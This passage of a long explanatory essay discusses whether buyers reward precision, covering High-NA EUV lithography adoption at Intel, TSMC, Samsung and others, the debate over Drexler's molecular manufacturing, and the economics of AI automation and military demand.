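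TechInsights thinks this is reasonable, because a machine that doubles the density of a chip is worth twice as much to its owner. That may be true, but then the savings go to ASML. If the machine's price and the chip's density both double while the machine prints the same number of wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) per hour, the lithography for each component costs the same as before, and any saving has to come from the rest of the factory.

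### The chipmakers that waited

The newest machines are called High-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and the finest line a machine can print shrinks as it grows. Going from 0.33 to 0.55 should make lines about 1.7 times finer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives the limits as 13 nanometres for a single exposure on the older EUV machines and 8 nanometres on the new ones. (Names such as "2nm" or "14A" are labels for generations of chips, and no longer correspond to the size of anything on them.)

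A chipmaker that wants lines finer than 13 nanometres can also keep its old machine and print the layer in two or more passes. At twice the price and the same speed, the machine cost of one High-NA pass is about that of two passes on the old one. High-NA therefore saves money only if it replaces more than two passes, or if skipping a pass saves enough on masks, etching and alignment. Each High-NA exposure also covers a smaller area, so a large chip may have to be printed in parts and stitched together.

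Huang (2026) reported in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that ten High-NA systems were running at four customers by September 2026, with three more on the way.

Intel was the first to adopt High-NA. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was shipping some Panther Lake processors with certain layers made on High-NA machines. Intel had qualified those layers on both High-NA and standard EUV machines, with matching yields, so it could evidently have made the same chips without High-NA. In September, ASML said Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA, including those for testing and research. In *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, van Gerven (2026) expects Intel to use the machines for its 14A generation, due in volume in 2028.

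Intel has reason to adopt High NA EUV early. Over a decade ago, it stayed with the technology before EUV while the Taiwanese company TSMC moved to EUV and took one customer after another, according to Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months* (2026).

This time TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, held back. The Edge Singapore reported in April 2026 that Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said TSMC had no current plans to adopt High-NA because it was still getting gains from ordinary EUV and the new machines were "very, very expensive". He judged High-NA by whether it offered a "meaningful, measurable benefit", according to Mujtaba in *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029*. But TrendForce reported in June that TSMC had already bought some of the machines. In September ASML announced that TSMC would start using them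 in volume production in 2030, and that TSMC expected more layers to need them as transistors became more complex.

ASML says Samsung plans to use High-NA in volume for memory by 2028, to simplify the process and make it more efficient. For processors and other logic chips, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Eyes High-NA EUV for 1nm around 2030* (2026) says Samsung had hoped to introduce it two generations sooner, but the technology still needed work. Money is also a difficulty, because Samsung's contract chipmaking business needs to become profitable again. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* that the debate was now more about financial returns than about yield.

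SK hynix, another big memory maker, installed a High-NA machine in 2025 and is also aiming for 2028, according to 박 and 황 (2026), in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*. Micron, the third, will use High-NA only after two more generations of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Új technológiai ütemtervet mutatott be a Micron* (2026). Export controls have kept even ordinary EUV machines from Chinese chipmakers since 2019, so they print fine features in many passes on older equipment, with higher costs and lower yields, as 박 and 황 describe.

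ASML and its customers also want to double the size of the masks, which would end the need for stitching. 박 and 황 report that ASML expects this to raise the machines' output by up to 40 percent. ASML is aiming for production in 2033.

TSMC, the market leader, could afford High-NA machines but decided to wait until about six years after Intel installed the first one. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the fourth premise, on which anyone who declines the better technique loses. Intel did lose by passing up EUV. It won't be clear for some years whether TSMC loses anything by waiting, but unlike Intel, it still had a cheaper way to improve its chips. A company loses out when its chips are worse for the money, and a less precise machine doesn't always make them worse. Still, all five companies now have a date or a generation in mind for High-NA, so defenders of the premise can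 fairly say that adoption has only been delayed.

### Gains from stacking

One of the cheaper ways to improve a computer is to put more silicon in it. Particle News' *TSMC sets 2029 targets for A13 and A12 delaying High-NA EUV* describes TSMC's plans to do this. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, about 8.6 square centimetres on ordinary EUV equipment, which limits the size of a single chip. TSMC already mounts several chips side by side on a shared base with dense wiring between them. In 2028 it intends to make such packages 14 times the area of a single exposure, or about 11 centimetres square, with room for about ten processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. In 2029 it plans to stack its most advanced chips directly on top of one another and to build systems the size of a whole wafer.

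By comparison, N2U, a refined version of TSMC's 2nm process, offers either 3 to 4 percent more speed or 8 to 10 percent lower power use than the version before it.

Micron is taking a similar approach. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the company will start bonding wafers together a generation before it adopts High-NA, and that it is developing memory that sits directly on the processor, with a target of two terabytes per second. Bonding also requires careful alignment, but the connections between chips are much coarser than the features inside them.

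This partly continues an older pattern. In Moore's accounts for 1975, bigger chips and cleverer designs had together contributed far more than finer features. Customers pay for computing, and manufacturers spend that money on precision only while it is the cheapest way to supply computing. So even the current boom, in which AI companies are paying for much of the new capacity, is weaker evidence of demand for finer control of matter than the amount of spending suggests.

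### A kind of precision that suits chips

Randall and colleagues argue that shrinking chip features has mostly not brought other kinds of very small machine closer, because chipmakers have excellent absolute precision but poor relative precision. Their errors are no more than a few nanometres, but the features are only about ten nanometres across. Randall and colleagues estimate that the relative error rose from about 5 percent to about 10 percent in the two decades to 2018, because the features shrank faster than the errors.

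The features on a modern chip have errors of about 10 percent of their size, which is very poor by the standards of mechanical engineering. The leaky cylinder that James Watt could not use had an error of 2 percent, so it was about five times as accurate for its size.

Chips work anyway because they are digital. In a circuit that runs at one volt, for example, anything above 0.7 volts might count as a 1 and anything below 0.3 as a 0. If a badly made transistor puts out 0.9 volts, the next stage still reads a 1 and passes on a full-strength signal. Each stage removes the error from the one before, so a chip can contain billions of mediocre transistors and still be extremely reliable. In a train of gears, by contrast, each gear passes its error on to the next.

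Randall had seen what happens without this protection while working on resonant tunnelling devices at Texas Instruments from 1986 to 1996. In these devices, electrons pass through barriers a few atoms thick by a quantum effect. The company built many good prototypes, including a simple circuit that ran at room temperature, but no successful product, because it could make the structures small enough but not sufficiently alike. The energy levels in such a device depend on its size. In the simplest model they vary as one over the square of the width, so a layer 10 percent too narrow has levels about 23 percent too high. The current is even more sensitive to errors in the barriers, because it falls exponentially with their thickness. If a barrier cuts the current by a factor of 22,000, making it 10 percent thinner lets through 2.7 times as much.

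Randall and colleagues think the same problem has held back most other complex products at this scale. They have a stake in this view, since they work at Zyvex Labs, which set out to develop molecular manufacturing, and their paper proposes building atom by atom with digital methods as the remedy. New devices also had to compete with silicon transistors that got cheaper every year, which may have hurt resonant tunnelling as much as its variability did. But their point about tools doesn't depend on this. Most of the equipment in nanotechnology laboratories was developed for chipmakers, so researchers who want to build something else start with machines designed for customers who could tolerate an error of 10 percent.

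Machine tool techniques that one industry paid for were often what the next one needed. Grinding machines, for example, were used to make bicycles and later cars. Chipmaking has also passed on its tools, but the precision its customers paid for has limited use in making products that aren't digital.

At least one process, atomic layer deposition, is an exception. A gas reacts with a surface and stops once the surface is covered, so each cycle adds the same very thin layer and the operator sets the thickness by counting cycles. According to TrendForce, Samsung is also making more use of the reverse process, atomic layer etching, because ordinary etching works poorly on such narrow features. The chip industry is paying for atomic-scale control in these processes, but only over the thickness of a layer or the depth of a cut, and lithography still sets the pattern across the surface.

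## Is molecular manufacturing possible, and why has the market not built it?

Chipmakers can control the thickness of a film to within an atom, but they print the pattern across it with light, which is less precise. Molecular manufacturing would need atomic control in every direction, throughout objects large enough to sell. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis, makes his most detailed case that physics allows this.

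### The factory in *Nanosystems*

Drexler now described a desktop factory rather than the tiny, mobile assemblers of his first book. Conveyors would carry reactive molecules to microscopic arms, which would press them onto a workpiece at chosen spots. Bigger arms would join the finished pieces into larger ones, and so on up to a product someone could hold.

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy listed the book's main figures in a review of the subject. The arms would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Each arm would perform more than a million operations a second. The factory could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (2 hours and 47 minutes), and production equipment could duplicate itself in the same time.

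A mechanical arm a micrometre long could perform a million operations a second, mostly because of its size. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler explained that moving parts a million times smaller can work a million times as often. If a metre-long arm makes one movement a second, a micrometre-long arm moving at the same speed can make a million, because each movement covers a millionth of the distance.

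The figures also limit the size of the arms. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. In 10,000 seconds, an arm working at a million operations a second makes 10¹⁰ placements, so if each placement adds one atom, the factory needs 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. If the factory itself weighs a kilogram, each arm and its share of the conveyors, motors and casing can contain at most 10¹⁰ atoms, which is about a fifth of the mass of a typical bacterium.

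In one of Drexler's proposed reactions, the arm carries a tool with a reactive carbon group at its tip. It pushes the group into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the group attaches without extra energy. Another double bond still holds the carbon to the tool, so the arm twists by 90 degrees to break half of that bond, then pulls away to break the other half.

The biggest prize is a factory that can make more factories. If one kilogram of equipment doubled every 10,000 seconds, its mass in kilograms after t seconds would be

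m(t) = 2^(t/10,000)

After 30 doublings, or about three and a half days, that comes to slightly more than a million tonnes.

Nobody could supply such a factory for long. If making a kilogram took ten kilowatt-hours, the last doubling alone would use about 1.9 trillion watts, roughly half of all the electricity the world generates. Feedstock and cooling would run short too. But the factory's value doesn't depend much on its speed. A factory that took a month to double would still grow from one kilogram to a million tonnes in two and a half years. A chip plant, by contrast, can't make another chip plant, and Zyvex Labs' *Molecular Nanotechnology* gives this as the reason each generation of plants costs more than the last.

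### What living cells prove

The physicist Richard Jones, one of Drexler's most careful critics, thinks Drexler's most compelling argument is that living cells already use molecular machines. His article *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) gives the examples of the molecular motors in muscle and the channels that control the flow of ions through a cell's membrane. Bacteria also show that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly, since some double in number every 20 minutes when food is plentiful.

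But a cell's machines don't work like small versions of factory machines. At that scale, water behaves like a thick liquid, its molecules constantly jostle everything in it (Brownian motion), and surfaces that touch tend to stick. Cells use the jostling to move molecules to where they are needed, and the forces between surfaces to help proteins assemble. Drexler's stiff gears and bearings would have to work despite these effects.

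According to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones accepts biology as an "existence proof" for advanced nanotechnology, but not as support for shrinking mechanical engineering to the size of atoms. He doesn't think Drexler's design contradicts any law of physics, but he considers it the least likely route to succeed and would rather copy the soft machinery of cells.

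### Fingers and enzymes

The American chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, went much further. In his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", he answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive.

Smalley argued that a reaction involves many atoms at once, so a robot would need a finger to control each of them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held. Drexler replied in 2003 that nobody had proposed such fingers. The robotic arms he proposed would hold a reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

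Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water, and that no living thing makes silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. He said chemical groups fixed beside the reaction could imitate the effects of a surrounding liquid. The arm would keep two molecules aligned, and away from anything else they might react with, while their own vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second.

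In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) cites the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in watery surroundings.

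His point about the short list is much harder to dismiss. General principles can't show how many reactions will work, so chemists would have to try them. Neither man said how long the list needs to be. If a dozen reactions were enough to build every part of a factory's arms and conveyors, the factory could copy itself, though its products would consist of only a few materials. Open Philanthropy reports that the physicist Philip Moriarty expects molecular manufacturing to be feasible only with a limited range of materials, and that Drexler discusses only a limited range.

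### Noise, heat and stray molecules

Jones made more specific objections in 2005 on his blog, Soft Machines. *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* begins with whether the parts would keep their shapes. Designers of molecular gears had assumed that a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and none is too strained. But atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves, and small parts have a lot of surface for their volume. Some small diamond clusters, for example, have a coating of graphite-like carbon.

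Thermal noise is another difficulty. Every part vibrates about its resting position, and the typical distance it strays in any one direction is

σ = √(k_B T / k)

Here T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and k is the stiffness of whatever holds the part. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.02 nanometres, so the part is more than 0.1 nanometres out of place about one time in a million. With a quarter of the stiffness, σ doubles and the part is that far out of place about one time in 70. This is why Drexler wanted diamond, which is extremely stiff.

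Jones accepted Drexler's calculation that the tip of an arm could stay within the width of an atom, but objected that it covered only the arm. In a complete machine the mountings wobble too, and nobody had simulated a complicated mechanism in which everything was free to move.

Jones worried about friction because the machines would be so powerful. *Nanosystems* describes motors that convert more than a billion watts per cubic centimetre, and a cooling system that can remove about 100,000 watts from the same volume. If the motors wasted 1 percent of their power as heat, they could fill no more than 1 percent of the factory before it overheated. At 10 percent waste, the limit would be 0.1 percent. Jones pointed out that researchers who had simulated sliding surfaces found much more friction than Drexler had estimated. Running the factory more slowly would reduce the heat, but it would also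 reduce output.

He thought the design for the motor itself was only an outline. The factory would also need an almost perfect vacuum inside, because stray molecules of water or oxygen would react with its parts, yet it has to take in raw materials from outside. Cells have pumps that select one kind of ion over another, but cells can tolerate some of the wrong ions getting through.

In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Robert Freitas and Merkle, who both worked on designs for molecular manufacturing, replied to a later article by Jones. They called his objections well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers", and said there were many more that he hadn't mentioned. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working toward a molecular manufacturing factory, has kept its own list of research challenges since 2001 and describes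 it as "almost certainly incomplete".

That reply is honest, but a long list of unsolved problems does not make the factory more likely. Jones had suggested calculations or experiments for each of his six problems. He said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal for the whole programme, he would reject it, offer $2 million for these preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years. The Foresight Institute later noted that no one had made a substantial effort to resolve the issues since 2008.

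### What the reviewers concluded

In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for making materials and devices, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006). In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do in a growing ice crystal. The bill had originally called for a study of molecular manufacturing. Mark Modzelewski, a spokesman for the nanotechnology industry, explained the change by saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

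Congress ended up asking whether self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. The answer was clearly yes, because manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple sensors. The National Research Council's committee also considered the harder question of whether people could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

Self-assembly alone would not be enough for molecular manufacturing. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a perfect product falls as the number of parts rises. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of going in the wrong place, a product with 100 parts comes out perfect about 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 parts the figure is 37 percent, and with 10,000 it is less than one in 20,000. Cells and factories avoid this by checking and sorting parts as they go.

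The committee wrote that the speed, error rates and efficiency Drexler's proposed systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It found the ideas difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

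It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite was launched 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison is fair to Drexler, but it doesn't show whether his factory will eventually be built.

The committee also estimated that factories would print at the atomic scale in about 40 years if the width of the finest lines continued to halve every five years. Those lines were 90 nanometres wide at the time, so at that rate they would be a little under 6 nanometres wide in 2026. High-NA machines, which are only now entering production, can print lines no narrower than 8 nanometres in a single exposure.

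Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. According to Open Philanthropy, it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But its long report gave the subject only two pages, which seem to discuss the assemblers in Drexler's first book, not the factory in *Nanosystems*.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the question in a report that GiveWell also published, dated June 2015, as *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. The reviewers interviewed five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. They found no consensus on feasibility and no generally accepted proof or refutation, though most of the interviewees thought some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, said it might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it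 to take longer. The decade has passed, but this doesn't refute the forecast, because it depended on that investment and agreement.

So critics have not refuted the fifth premise, that physics permits both ends, for manufacturing, but it has little positive support. No reviewer found a law of physics that rules out Drexler's factory. Nor has anyone shown that it could reach useful speeds and error rates, and a very slow or unreliable factory might be possible but worthless to a buyer.

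### A trillion dollars in 40 years

Even a very large prize can be worth little to an investor who has to wait for it. Suppose molecular manufacturing would pay a trillion dollars in 40 years, the chance of success is 10 percent, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. Today the prize is worth

0.1 × $1,000 billion / 1.1⁴⁰ ≈ $2.2 billion

The wait divides the value of the prize by 45, and the risk divides it by another 10. Rivals would then copy the result. If the inventor kept 5 percent of the gain, the prize would be worth $110 million to the inventor, before research costs.

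A modest improvement, such as a better coating, might have an even chance of earning its inventor $10 billion ten years from now. That chance would be worth $1.9 billion today, 17 times as much as the inventor's share of the trillion. This is why investors prefer research that produces something to sell along the way.

Discounting is only part of the explanation. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. Spread evenly and discounted at the same rate, that is $92 million today. An investor who believed in the 10 percent chance and expected to keep 5 percent of the gain could just about justify funding the first decade, and could stop if the results were bad. At a 1 percent chance, that share would be worth only $11 million.

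Investors' beliefs about feasibility therefore matter as much as how long they have to wait. Drexler wrote in 2003 that the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was infeasible had held back American progress. On his blog, Jones replied to similar complaints that there was no conspiracy. He sat on funding panels, and said that very few scientists applied for such grants because very few thought it had "the remotest chance of working". Both could be right, since scientists don't believe in molecular manufacturing without demonstrations, and nobody pays for those until more people believe it can work.

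Governments can be more patient than investors. In the same letter, Drexler wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". But that argument normally has little force until a rival is ahead. Once one country has a working weapon, others have a strong reason to copy it. They have much less reason to spend heavily on a machine that most of their own scientists think won't work and that no other country seems close to building.

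Drexler had also changed his account of how people would develop molecular manufacturing. In 1986 he described a route where each step would pay for itself and nobody had to be aiming for an assembler. By 2003 he was writing that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve it, and that it would take a deliberate engineering programme to design parts that worked together. That may well be true, but he had given up the part of his argument that made the outcome seem almost inevitable.

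### Where the research money went

The United States set up a public programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with a 2015 budget of more than $1.5 billion. Open Philanthropy found that none of this money went to a focused effort on molecular manufacturing, although some of the research was relevant. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, was one of the few organisations devoted to the subject, and its revenue in 2013 was about $814,000.

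The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers had molecular manufacturing in mind, not the industry's "stain-free nano-pants", when they invested in nanotechnology and talked about its industrial potential.

The products that reached the shops were modest. Jones listed stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers could make all of these by adding very small particles or fibres to products they already sold, without building new factories or putting the particles in exact places.

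Jones thought such products were useful even when frivolous, since sales of music players were then paying for better data storage. But he also wrote that Drexler's approach had "no big economic pressures driving the research forward", unlike the shrinking of silicon chips. This is a serious problem for the first premise, because buyers had been rewarding precision for two centuries and chipmakers were spending billions on it, yet very little of the money went toward building with molecules.

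### Zyvex and the hydrogen layer

The best example of an attempt to build it is Zyvex, which the American entrepreneur Jim Von Ehr founded in 1997 to develop molecular manufacturing. In an early paper, the company called nanotechnology "almost certain" to arrive within 20 years. The paper's copyright date is 2004–2010, so the 20 years end between 2024 and 2030.

Zyvex understood that it needed income along the way, so it planned five phases. It would start by selling tools for moving molecules and structures of fewer than 100 atoms, then move on to bulk materials, complex objects such as implants to restore hearing, computers, and finally tiny robots. The company wrote that it had to find a commercially valuable product that nobody could make economically in another way.

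Nanotechnology had led to some useful commercial products by 2018, including plastics strengthened with carbon nanotubes, but they were fairly simple. Randall and colleagues at Zyvex Labs wrote that it pained them to admit that nanotechnology had "failed to live up to its promises". They blamed the lack of manufacturing precision, but still expected to reach molecular manufacturing eventually.

Their method starts with a flat silicon surface covered by a single layer of hydrogen atoms. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a needle, whose tip can be a single atom, across the surface. Electrons from the needle knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, exposing the reactive silicon underneath. The operator then lets in a gas that reacts only where the hydrogen is missing, depositing silicon, titanium dioxide or phosphorus there. The microscope can also check the surface for hydrogen it failed to remove,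 and remove it.

Zyvex positioned the needle to within the required 0.13 nanometres at room temperature. That tolerance is close to the 0.1 nanometres in *Nanosystems*. So by 2018, positioning was no longer the main obstacle on a flat surface.

Speed was a much bigger problem. The microscope removed about 100 atoms a second, compared with the million operations a second that Drexler wanted from each arm. At that rate it exposed about a twentieth of a square micrometre an hour. Randall and colleagues proposed making scanners small enough for seven million to fit in the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Even with all of them working at once, exposing the whole wafer would take about 21 years. They thought they could make each scanner at least ten times faster, but never expected to compete with ordinary lithography.

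The chemistry was unreliable too. When the researchers tried to place a single phosphorus atom, it often failed to attach, and when it did, it could be off by one spacing of the silicon crystal. Each cycle of silicon growth covered only about a third of the surface, which made it hard to build a second layer. These results are better support for Smalley's doubts about reliable reactions than anything in his letters.

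Researchers have also formed bonds by moving atoms mechanically. According to the National Research Council's review, Hla and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope in 2000 to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Randall and colleagues describe how Robert Wolkow's group picked up a hydrogen atom at low temperature and put it back onto a bare silicon atom. So a mechanical tool can make a bond at a chosen place, but a desk-sized factory would have to make about 5 × 10²⁵ such bonds for each kilogram of product.

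### Looking for a first customer

Randall and colleagues concluded that they needed niche markets with large margins. They didn't expect help from chipmakers, whose tools were too specialised and too expensive for small markets.

One of their ideas gets around the slowness of the microscope by using it only once, to make a very small template covered in uniform pillars. A machine would then stamp the pattern repeatedly across a large sheet to make filters with holes of almost exactly the same size. Only the template would have to be very precise. Drug and chemical companies might pay well for such filters, because better filtering saves energy.

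Quantum computing was the more promising market. In one design, a single phosphorus atom buried in silicon stores each quantum bit, the computer's basic unit of information. Its makers have to put the atoms in the right places, and no less precise method would work. Michelle Simmons's group at the University of New South Wales used the hydrogen method to do this, and Silicon Quantum Computing raised an initial 83 million Australian dollars to commercialise it. Public money came from the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

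This is the kind of demand the first premise requires, because an error of a few atoms ruins the buyer's product. But the buyer wants only a small number of phosphorus atoms in a thin layer of silicon, and doesn't need a machine that builds in three dimensions, let alone one that can copy itself. Success with this type of quantum computer would fund better microscopes, but not most of Drexler's factory.

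Drexler preferred to start with biological molecules, a route that AI-designed proteins may have made easier. In a talk at a Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) argued that chemists' ways of making a reaction happen at one particular site don't scale up to large structures, and that self-assembly requires the designer to encode the whole structure in the components. A machine that controlled where each component went could use much simpler ones.

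He had in mind a molecular 3D printer that would assemble itself in liquid. Light-controlled motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre to uncover a chosen spot on the surface, where a building block drifting in the liquid would attach. The printer's parts would be too soft to position small molecules accurately, but it could build stiffer machines, which could build still stiffer ones. Jones, who likes the soft machines, told Open Philanthropy that he doubted anyone could get from them to the hard ones. As he had explained in his blog post, the soft machines need water and constant jostling, whereas the hard ones need a vacuum and as little movement as possible.

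Progress on this route has also been slow. In 2016 three chemists won a Nobel Prize for molecular machines. One of them, Bernard Feringa, had designed a molecule-sized car. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* says the parts for such machines are still made piecemeal, and quotes Drexler's 2022 remark that researchers were still building tools to build tools. The next year, participants at a San Francisco workshop compared proposals for a first machine. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) lists two versions of a molecular printer among them. One would put molecular blocks in place, and the other would activate chosen spots on a surface so that the blocks could attach there on their own.

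## Why do firms and states pay for machine intelligence?

Developers of machine intelligence have found customers at almost every stage of development, because a program that does only part of an office job can still save an employer money. Zyvex, by contrast, had to search for customers who would pay for atomic precision.

### The world's wage bill

Employers in most economies spend more on wages than on anything else. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues' company, describes its market by citing total wages of around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Saving 1 percent of the world's wages would save employers about $600 billion a year.

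A developer also has to create an AI model only once. If development costs $1 billion, that comes to $1,000 per job if the model does a million jobs, and $1 per job if it does a billion. Running the copies also costs money, since they need chips and electricity. The AI company Anthropic charges for its models' output by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for the previous version. At that price, a 1,000-word letter costs about five cents. An agent, a program that works through a long task on its own, can use millions of tokens and cost more than $100.

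A developer of machine intelligence can sell each version while working on the next, whereas an investor in molecular manufacturing might wait decades for most of the reward. Anthropic's revenue reportedly reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of the world's wages, and the company earned it with models that could not do most jobs unaided.

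AI companies can expect to earn only part of the wage bill, though. Suppose software can do a job for $2,000 that an employer now pays someone $50,000 to do. A sole supplier might charge $40,000. If there are several suppliers, competition pushes the price down toward $2,000, and the employer or its customers keep most of the saving. Some of this is already happening. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Low prices strengthen the second premise, that buyers reward machine intelligence, but they reduce returns for the people who financed the models.

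### What states are buying

States have a motive that doesn't depend on wages. A firm buys software if it saves more than it costs, but an army also has to consider what its enemies have. Barnett and colleagues compare AI to nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them, because no conventional weapon was nearly as powerful. They also expect any country that doesn't adopt AI to fall far behind economically, and a poorer country can't afford as large an army.

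Demand for a more accurate hunting rifle eventually stops, but an arms race may have no such stopping point, because whatever one side has becomes less useful when the other side improves. If both buy equally good systems, neither gains an advantage, but each would have been worse off if it had stopped alone. (Whether they could agree to stop together is a separate question.)

Governments don't have to fund the early steps either, since commercial models already have military uses. Anthropic limits what Fable 5.2 will do in cybersecurity because people could use it for wide-reaching cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved users, scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3 percent for the previous version. Finding such flaws helps an intelligence agency break into other networks and protect its own. A government that doubts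 the value of AI can buy a subscription and try it, which it can't do with molecular manufacturing.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker because one test was enough to show what an atomic bomb could do, whereas an army may have to change its procedures and retrain its staff before a better language model helps it much. The military incentive is therefore clearest in areas such as cyberattack, where the software can carry out most of an operation itself.

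### Cleaning a thousand rooms

Barnett and colleagues argue that somebody will inevitably build AI systems that replace workers, because in the long run these will be far more competitive than tools that help people work. They accept that AI will mostly assist workers in the short run, since its abilities are limited.

Their example is cleaning a room. A cleaner could be given a vacuum, or a robotic arm that picks up trash, but every room would still need a person in it. If a manufacturer instead built a humanoid robot that could clean the whole room alone, it could make a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once, without any cleaners.

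A standard formula shows why one remaining person can matter so much. Let h be the share of the original working time that still needs a person, and suppose machines do everything else s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person must do 10 percent of a job and machines do the rest 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about nine times as fast. Faster machines can't raise that above ten times while the person still does that 10 percent. If a machine does that part 100 times as fast too, the whole job goes 100 times as fast. Automating the last tenth of a job can therefore speed it up more than automating the first nine tenths did. This is the best support for Barnett and colleagues' argument.

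Automation can make a task faster without making it cheaper. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and takes an hour to clean a room by hand, or 15 minutes with good tools. The tools cut the wages per room from $20 to $5, so a robot can now save at most $5 per room instead of $20. If the robot costs $6 per room, a hotel will keep hiring cleaners as long as it can find them. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, but they cost a thousand times as much as one. Full automation becomes worthwhile when robots get cheap enough or cleaners get scarce enough, and better tools for cleaners can delay that.

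Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks for the software that controls them. In August 2026 the best system could complete 25 percent of the tasks at least four times out of five, up from 17 percent a year earlier. By November the best system could complete 43 percent. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in the ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks that involve real machines remain unsolved. If the recent pace continues, Playground expects that within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, for about $12 each. A cleaner paid $20 an hour earns $12 in 36 minutes, so a robot at that price would save money only on jobs that take a person longer.

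### When is a person worth keeping?

Even when a machine can do the whole job, an employer may want somebody to check it. Suppose the machine makes a serious mistake in a share p of its jobs, each mistake costs L, and a reviewer catches a share q of them. The reviewer is worth a fee of w per job if

p × q × L > w

If 5 percent of jobs contain a mistake that costs $10,000, and a $100 review catches 80 percent of those mistakes, the review saves an average of $400 per job and is well worth buying. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, the review saves only $80, and the employer should drop it. But if a mistake costs $1 million, the review pays for itself until the error rate falls below one in 8,000.

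Legal liability raises L, which is one reason to expect people to stay longest in work such as medicine. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a failed tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After such a failure, a hospital has good reason to distrust even a much better tool, because it doesn't know the new tool's error rate and the usual way to find out is to have doctors check the results.

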